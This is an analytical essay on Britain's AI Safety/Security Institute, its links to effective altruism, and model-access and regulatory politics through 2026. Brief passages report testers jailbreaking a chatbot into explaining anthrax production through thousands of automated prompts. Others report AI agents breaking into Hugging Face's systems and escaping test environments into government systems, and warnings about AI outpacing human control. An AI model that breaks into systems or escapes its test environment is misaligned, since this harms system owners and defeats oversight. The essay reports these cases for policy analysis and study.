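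The close ties he described were real. They included the grants and investments, and also the roles of GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, who chaired its advisory board while leading work on long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI acknowledged that such dual roles required careful attention to conflicts of interest.

Michael Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, denied that effective altruism served AI companies. He said people inspired by it had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many grantees now supported "strong regulation of AI over objections from industry players". The July licensing paper is poor evidence for this, since eight of its authors were affiliated with AI companies. Later events are better evidence. When ministers again put off binding rules in February 2024, CLTR warned that delay would leave existing harms unaddressed. In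 *From Turing to Tomorrow*, GovAI researchers called for a regulator to oversee the development of the most advanced AI.

Sam Altman of OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. He told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute. CLTR and GovAI made a joint submission with OpenAI in 2022, but by 2025 GovAI wanted more binding rules than the government would adopt. That is some evidence against Miotti's charge of subservience, though asking for a regulator is much milder than trying to stop the companies.

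The companies have so far avoided both compulsory testing and licences. In February 2024, Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually want binding requirements for the most capable systems, but saw no immediate need for them. Labour promised such rules in its manifesto that summer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted a narrow bill on frontier AI within weeks, but Parliament had not passed one by early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

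This outcome suits the companies, but talk of extinction may not have caused it, since a government can defer to them for other reasons. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that Labour may have delayed for fear of losing investment, particularly from the United States. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he was dealing with companies that were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation and urged "a bit of sense of humility". Shearer and Davies (2025), in *Code Dependency*, also found Labour deferential, and warned that its plans for growth through AI could reinforce technology monopolies.

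### Did the companies give the access they promised?

In June 2023, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models. This committed the companies to very little, because the phrase did not specify how early the access would come, which models it covered or how closely officials could examine them.

After officials dropped their early request for the models' weights, they had to work out how to test systems on the companies' own computers. They worried that company staff would watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. TIME reports a compromise in which the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. This helped protect the tests, but officials believed they had to keep the companies friendly because AISI could do nothing without access.

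The promise was poorly kept in its first year. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. That month, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) described "real engagement" from the companies, but mentioned only one frontier model that AISI had tested before release. The two accounts are compatible but give very different impressions.

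Access then improved. According to TIME, AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI gave testers more access for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, they could use versions unavailable to the public, including ones built to be helpful without the usual refusals. They could also read the reasoning of the system that monitored the models for safety. The testers found more than a dozen weaknesses and OpenAI made changes in response, which is the clearest case of AISI's work making a product safer.

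Google DeepMind, however, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving AISI access beforehand. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking international promises on safety, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. One of them was Des Browne, who had praised *Future Proof* and had ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. At least one politician close to these groups was willing to publicly criticise a leading AI company.

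The public learned about Gemini 2.5 Pro only because journalists kept asking. No rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company refuses access, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the institute's clearest failure. Developers were still not required to share their models in September 2025, according to *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025). AISI also often keeps its results secret, citing security and intellectual property, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on them.

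The companies kept their promise for some important models but not others, and Britain could not compel them to keep it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has praised AISI for moving as quickly as a start-up. His praise may be deserved, but a company has good reason to like a tester that finds its mistakes and cannot stop its launches. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this arrangement to letting a drug company set the standards for its own medicine while the regulator cannot refuse approval.

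### Was the expertise too narrow?

Jack Stilgoe, who helped lead policy work at the publicly funded research programme Responsible AI, worried about the Taskforce's lack of diversity. He said it would be "really, really bad" if a narrow range of interests captured its agenda, and called alignment "a false solution to an imaginary problem". The second remark goes much further than the first, since someone who thinks alignment is a real and urgent problem could still want the Taskforce to hear from employment lawyers.

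The EA-funded think tank CLTR and its critics held similar views on who should be consulted. Luke Kemp had warned about placing think-tank staff in government, and his warning is harder to dismiss as hostility to the whole subject because he worked at an existential risk centre himself. Jess Whittlestone of CLTR replied that she too wanted more independent experts. CLTR repeated this after the summit, asking the government to draw on "a wider base of civil society expertise" to scrutinise the companies. It had also sent an adviser to a roundtable on the meaning of AI safety, run by Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the open letter.

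AISI's choice of research subjects shows what the government did with this advice. In his *Third progress report* (2024), Hogarth announced four areas of testing: misuse, autonomous systems, safeguards and effects on society. The table splits misuse into its two parts and compares the plan with later work.

| Subject | Planned in February 2024 | In the first published results, May 2024 | On AISI's current list of examples |
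|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, as autonomy, control and alignment |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on society | Yes | No | Yes, as human influence and societal resilience |
| Bias, privacy or workers' rights as separate subjects | No | No | No |

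AISI has studied AI's effects on society as well as its dangerous capabilities, but it started publishing results on dangerous capabilities first. It now studies human influence (how AI could change people's views and reduce their autonomy) and resilience (how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors). An effective altruist and a trade unionist could both care about these important questions, but the open letter raised different ones, about dismissals, loans and policing.

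The list doesn't show how much effort each subject gets, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't break down its more than 100 technical staff by subject. Its examples leave out chemical and biological misuse, but that doesn't mean the work stopped, since AISI tested GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse.

The changes in staff fit the same pattern. Rumman Chowdhury, the recruit best known for work on accountability, had left by February 2024, partly to concentrate on other projects, according to Hogarth. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined to lead the research on society. He was well qualified to study how people respond to AI, but had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days. Of the six leaders now listed on AISI's website, two are technology investors, two came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one is Summerfield and one rose within AISI. None of their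 short biographies mentions experience in civil liberties, trade unions or consumer protection.

There is a reasonable case for this specialisation. Britain already had regulators for banks, medicines and data protection, but hardly anyone in government could test a frontier model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the institutes deliberately left out parts of AI governance, and that this gave them technical problems science could tackle and a mission other countries could share. Even Yann LeCun, who mocked "doomers", welcomed AISI because he hoped it would bring data to a field full of speculation.

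The strongest argument against the focus on frontier AI is that it could weaken the institute's own work on catastrophic risks. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "AI safety" comes to mean only the prevention of future catastrophes, governments will exclude people who understand smaller harms and whose knowledge may help with large ones. A developer that can't stop its model from treating loan applicants differently because of their names has reason to doubt that it can stop the model from helping a terrorist. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) adds that safety depends on both the system and the people and organisations around it. An aircraft that passes every factory test can still crash if the airline neglects its maintenance.

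The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed combining the two kinds of expertise by having AISI work with sector regulators to test AI products where people use them, perhaps starting with tools the government was trying out. To test an AI system that helps decide which patients a hospital treats first, for example, AISI's machine learning researchers would need to work with nurses, the medical regulator and patients whom the system had put at the back of the queue.

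## Did the ties last after Sunak left office?

Rishi Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, and Labour's Keir Starmer became prime minister. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer two years later. After Sunak left, the AI Security Institute (AISI) more than tripled its technical staff, one of its leaders became Starmer's AI adviser, and in November 2026 Burnham quoted its warnings to a committee of MPs. This growth and continued access to Downing Street suggest that AISI did not depend on a few advisers who happened to share a worry with Sunak.

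The AI Safety Institute's survival under the new government is weak evidence on its own that the ties lasted, because ministers seldom close a small public body that other countries admire, whatever they think of the ideas behind it. It matters more whether the new ministers promoted the same people, gave them more money and acted on their advice.

### Where the people went

| Person | Known tie to effective altruism (EA) | Role in 2023 | Later roles |
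|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Career tie | Joined the Taskforce in October | AISI's chief technology officer, then also the prime minister's AI adviser, now AISI's vice-chair |
| Matt Clifford | Shared concern | Adviser to Sunak, vice-chair of the advisory board | Author of Labour's AI plan, adviser to Starmer, now at Anthropic |
| Ian Hogarth | Shared concern | Chair of the Taskforce | Still chair of AISI in February 2025 |
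| Ollie Ilott | None known | Director of the Taskforce | Reported head of a new AI Taskforce in 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Funding and career ties | Member of the advisory board | Head of AI safety at the American institute from April 2024 |
| Rishi Sunak | None known | Prime minister | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic from October 2025 |

Leung's career is the best evidence that the ties lasted. Before she worked for OpenAI, she helped found and lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She also sat on the board of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and co-wrote the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. AISI had promoted her to chief technology officer by May 2024, while Sunak was still in office. In August 2025 Starmer made her his AI adviser. She reported directly to him and to the technology secretary,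 and divided her time between No 10 and AISI, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). Her appointment made a former CLTR board member an adviser to the prime minister, whereas under Sunak CLTR is only known to have reached his advisers.

But her job was much wider than preventing catastrophes. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* described it as both unlocking the benefits of AI and preparing for its effects. When she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up AISI, for an AI deal with Ukraine, and for setting up AI Growth Zones, where the government speeds up planning permission and power connections for data centres.

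Leung has only partly left. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Clifford also did well under Labour, but mainly as an advocate of growth. In January 2025 Starmer accepted all 50 recommendations in Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which covered data centres, the growth zones and AI in public services. In the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), ministers called this a marked change from their predecessors' approach and complained that "blockers" had controlled public debate for too long. Eighteen months earlier Clifford had been encouraging people at an EA conference to work on AI safety in government. He may have believed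 in both growth and AI safety all along, as Sunak did, but his staying on is poor evidence that Labour had adopted the movement's priorities. He left his job as adviser at the end of July 2025 for personal reasons.

Clifford and Sunak, two of the main figures in the decisions of 2023, have since worked for Anthropic, a company whose models AISI tests. Sunak said he would give his pay from the two companies to charity. Neither man had these jobs in 2023, so they can't show what he intended then. They give some support to critics who feared that the government and the companies were growing too close, a different worry from the one about effective altruism.

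AISI also appointed senior researchers from outside this small group. By May 2024 Geoffrey Irving and the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield had joined Yarin Gal as research directors, according to the AI Security Institute.

### Money and staff

AISI now has £66 million a year, more than three times the Taskforce's annual funding if its £100 million was meant to last five years. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and has more than 100 technical staff today, so most of this growth came after Sunak left office.

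In May 2026, Satariano and Mozur reported in *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Arabic version of a New York Times article, that AISI had £360 million in public funding. That is more than five times its current annual budget, so it must cover several years. They counted about 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, which is slightly fewer than AISI's own figure.

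In 2024 the American institute hired Christiano, who had stronger ties to effective altruism than anyone else on the Taskforce's first board. It has since changed its name more than once, and it receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Having someone from the movement in a senior post evidently did not guarantee generous funding. British ministers of both parties chose to spend more, and Labour did so while also trying to attract investment from the AI companies.

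### What the new name changed

In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. It said AISI would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and would have a new team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that AISI had previously invited grant applications on subjects such as AI systems that reinforce social biases in transport or the emergency services. Bias had therefore been a small part of AISI's work until the change.

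Hogarth insisted that the focus had been on security from the start. Much of the testing did focus on security, but in 2023 ministers had listed bias and misinformation among the risks AISI was meant to study. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had any plan to deal with such harms. Meyer asked who would monitor bias in AI from then on and had received no answer when he published.

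Meyer also concluded, too quickly, that AISI had stopped watching for risks to society and no longer seemed to be studying how people might lose control of AI. AISI later published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and its 2026 warning to Burnham was about losing control of AI.

Donald Trump's return to the White House explains the change better than effective altruism does, though AISI's choice to keep the catastrophic risks that EA donors care about and drop the subject that interested them least could suggest EA influence. Trump had just cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration was hostile to diversity policies. That same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer thought Britain was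 aligning itself with Washington. And CLTR had complained the year before that the government was leaving existing harms unaddressed.

At the same time, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's chatbot, Claude, could improve public services, and to use Anthropic's data on how people use AI at work. Neither side mentioned money, and ministers said they wanted similar agreements with other AI companies. The deal made the British state a possible customer of a company whose models one of its institutes was testing. This conflict would have been just as awkward with Google, and Amodei's links to the EA movement add little to it.

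### What AISI tests in 2026

Much of AISI's testing involves trying to make models misbehave. Satariano and Mozur describe four of its experts tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. The same team got hacking advice from the latest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The team found serious weaknesses in every leading model it tested and reported them to the companies, which tried to fix them.

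In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but held back its general release because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement. In this case, at least, Britain got the "early or priority access" that Sunak had asked for and been vaguely promised in 2023.

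The AI Security Institute also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on a company's own computers. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so if the gap is five months, defenders have about five months to prepare for whatever the best closed model can do today.

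AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. It first found that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over two years, the tasks become eight times longer if their length doubles every eight months, and about 28 times longer if it doubles every five.

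Both an effective altruist worried about extinction and the head of GCHQ would want to know all this, and that overlap probably helped AISI to survive. Its supporters in 2026 include people who want better cyber defences or more British influence in the world, whether or not they have an opinion about the long-run future.

### Losing access to American models

The worst threat to AISI since 2023 came in June 2026, when Trump imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic had to block foreign users, and British users lost access for three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence write in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that the controls cut off AISI too.

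By October AISI was testing models again. Narayan announced in a speech on 12 October that AISI's work now included Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. It isn't clear exactly when AISI regained access, or whether it did so for every model at the same time.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge AISI "highly effective", credit it with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before their release, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model. Even a British law might not have helped in June, since Anthropic would have faced one government demanding access and another forbidding it. Friendly advisers in Downing Street could do little about that conflict, whether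 or not they had ties to effective altruism.

### Another AI Taskforce

On 24 July 2026, soon after Burnham took office, the government announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. In the same week it abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as a separate department, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses the Taskforce.

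The new Taskforce closely resembles the Foundation Model Taskforce as it was in April 2023, before Sunak began to talk about extinction. Its remit is to transform public services and unlock economic growth, and it too is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Ministers created it to promote AI adoption, three years after the first taskforce turned from adoption to safety. They kept AISI alongside it, but the announcement mentioned the institute only to say where it would go.

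Patrick Vallance chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister, as Hogarth did in 2023. He was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and later a science minister under Labour. Narayan leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Coleman and Lawrence write that Ollie Ilott has been chosen to head it, presumably as its senior official. The government's announcement doesn't mention him, so the claim depends on their account, but Ed Lawrence, a former Treasury adviser, is probably well informed.

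At least two people from the 2023 Taskforce, Ilott and Leung, seem to have roles in the new taskforce. Of the two, only Leung has a known career tie to effective altruism. Ilott, who came to the first Taskforce from Sunak's private office, now seems to be doing a similar job for a Labour prime minister. The people who have lasted are those who learned how to run AI policy inside Whitehall, and only some of them came from EA-funded groups.

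Coleman and Lawrence want the new Taskforce to concentrate on one aim, securing guaranteed long-term access to the best AI for Britain. They regard AISI's skill as the country's main bargaining chip. They also suggest that Britain develop technology to check whether the United States and China were keeping to any agreement to slow down AI. Many effective altruists would like such an agreement. Coleman and Lawrence argue for the technology because it would make Britain hard to ignore.

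### The letter to Burnham

When Burnham took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. On 30 November he told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that the world was at a "tipping point". He relied on a letter from AISI's two directors published that day, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

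The letter was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. AISI thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain", but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham told the MPs he did not want to be alarmist and that it was not "all doom".

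He then announced several measures, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.
- Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.
- AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
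- The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

The prime minister clearly listened to AISI in 2026. The advisers put their warning in writing, and he asked them to publish it and quoted it when he explained his policy. No advice from 2023 is as well documented, because nobody has published what Clifford or anyone else told Sunak that spring.

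It is harder to say whether the letter was decisive. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing. The journalist Tom Ough, whom The Week quotes, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The letter might have had just a polite reply if the attack had not happened. But without AISI, Burnham might have treated the attack only as a cyber security problem and said much less about losing control.

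In 2021 Ord and his colleagues classed AI that did not share human values as an extreme risk, in a report published by a think tank with EA donors. Five years later government officials were giving a prime minister a similar warning. By then AISI had its own test results to cite, and the heads of the leading companies were voicing similar fears. This shared concern doesn't show that de Zoete or Burnikell has any tie to the movement.

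### CLTR and the missing AI bill

Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant gave CLTR a secure income for three years, but Open Philanthropy lists it as a biosecurity grant, so it may not have paid for CLTR's work on AI.

In September 2025 CLTR published a report on how Britain should prepare for AI emergencies, such as the misuse of a model to disrupt the power supply. CLTR wrote that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and called the companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile". As summarised by Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, CLTR borrowed its plan from Britain's approach to biological security and set four aims:

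- **Anticipation.** The government should have access to information about threats from frontier AI, so that it can assess them before they materialise.
- **Prevention.** Government and companies should take proportionate steps against the threats they know about.
- **Preparation.** They should regularly rehearse their response together, with the leading AI companies taking part.
- **Response.** In an emergency, ministers should be able to demand information from AI companies, give them orders and, if necessary, restrict access to a model.

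CLTR wanted an AI bill to include the last of these powers and a duty on companies to report serious incidents. It also asked for a national AI security strategy. The plan follows the same logic as *Future Proof*, which called for someone in government to be responsible for each danger before it arrived. It is also tougher than anything Sunak's government accepted from CLTR in 2023.

In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but its AI update of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. In his October speech Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He planned to amend a cyber security bill already before the House of Lords so that organisations would identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that this contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation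 on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She pointed out that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, such as a hospital or a power company, and not on the company whose AI caused the damage.

CLTR had asked for incident reporting a year before Narayan proposed it. That is weak evidence of influence, since the attack on Hugging Face gave ministers an obvious reason to want such reports. Ministers have not adopted the emergency powers, the more distinctive part of CLTR's plan.

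Pressure for a bill now comes from well beyond the EA-funded groups. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a dedicated regulator, citing discrimination, lost privacy and the risk that AI might escape human control (Mondaq, *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*). Backbenchers have introduced several bills of their own, most recently on "artificial superintelligence", but such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

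In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, went further. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) described AI agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. The MPs found ten gaps in the law, including the lack of any power to see a model, make companies report incidents or stop dangerous development. They wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and delay or ban a model's release. AISI would supply the technical evidence, the regulator would enforce the rules, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

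These powers go at least as far as the licence that GovAI and CLTR researchers had suggested in July 2023. The committee gave economic as well as safety reasons. It calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that people would not adopt a technology they didn't trust. Michelle Donelan had said much the same in April 2023.
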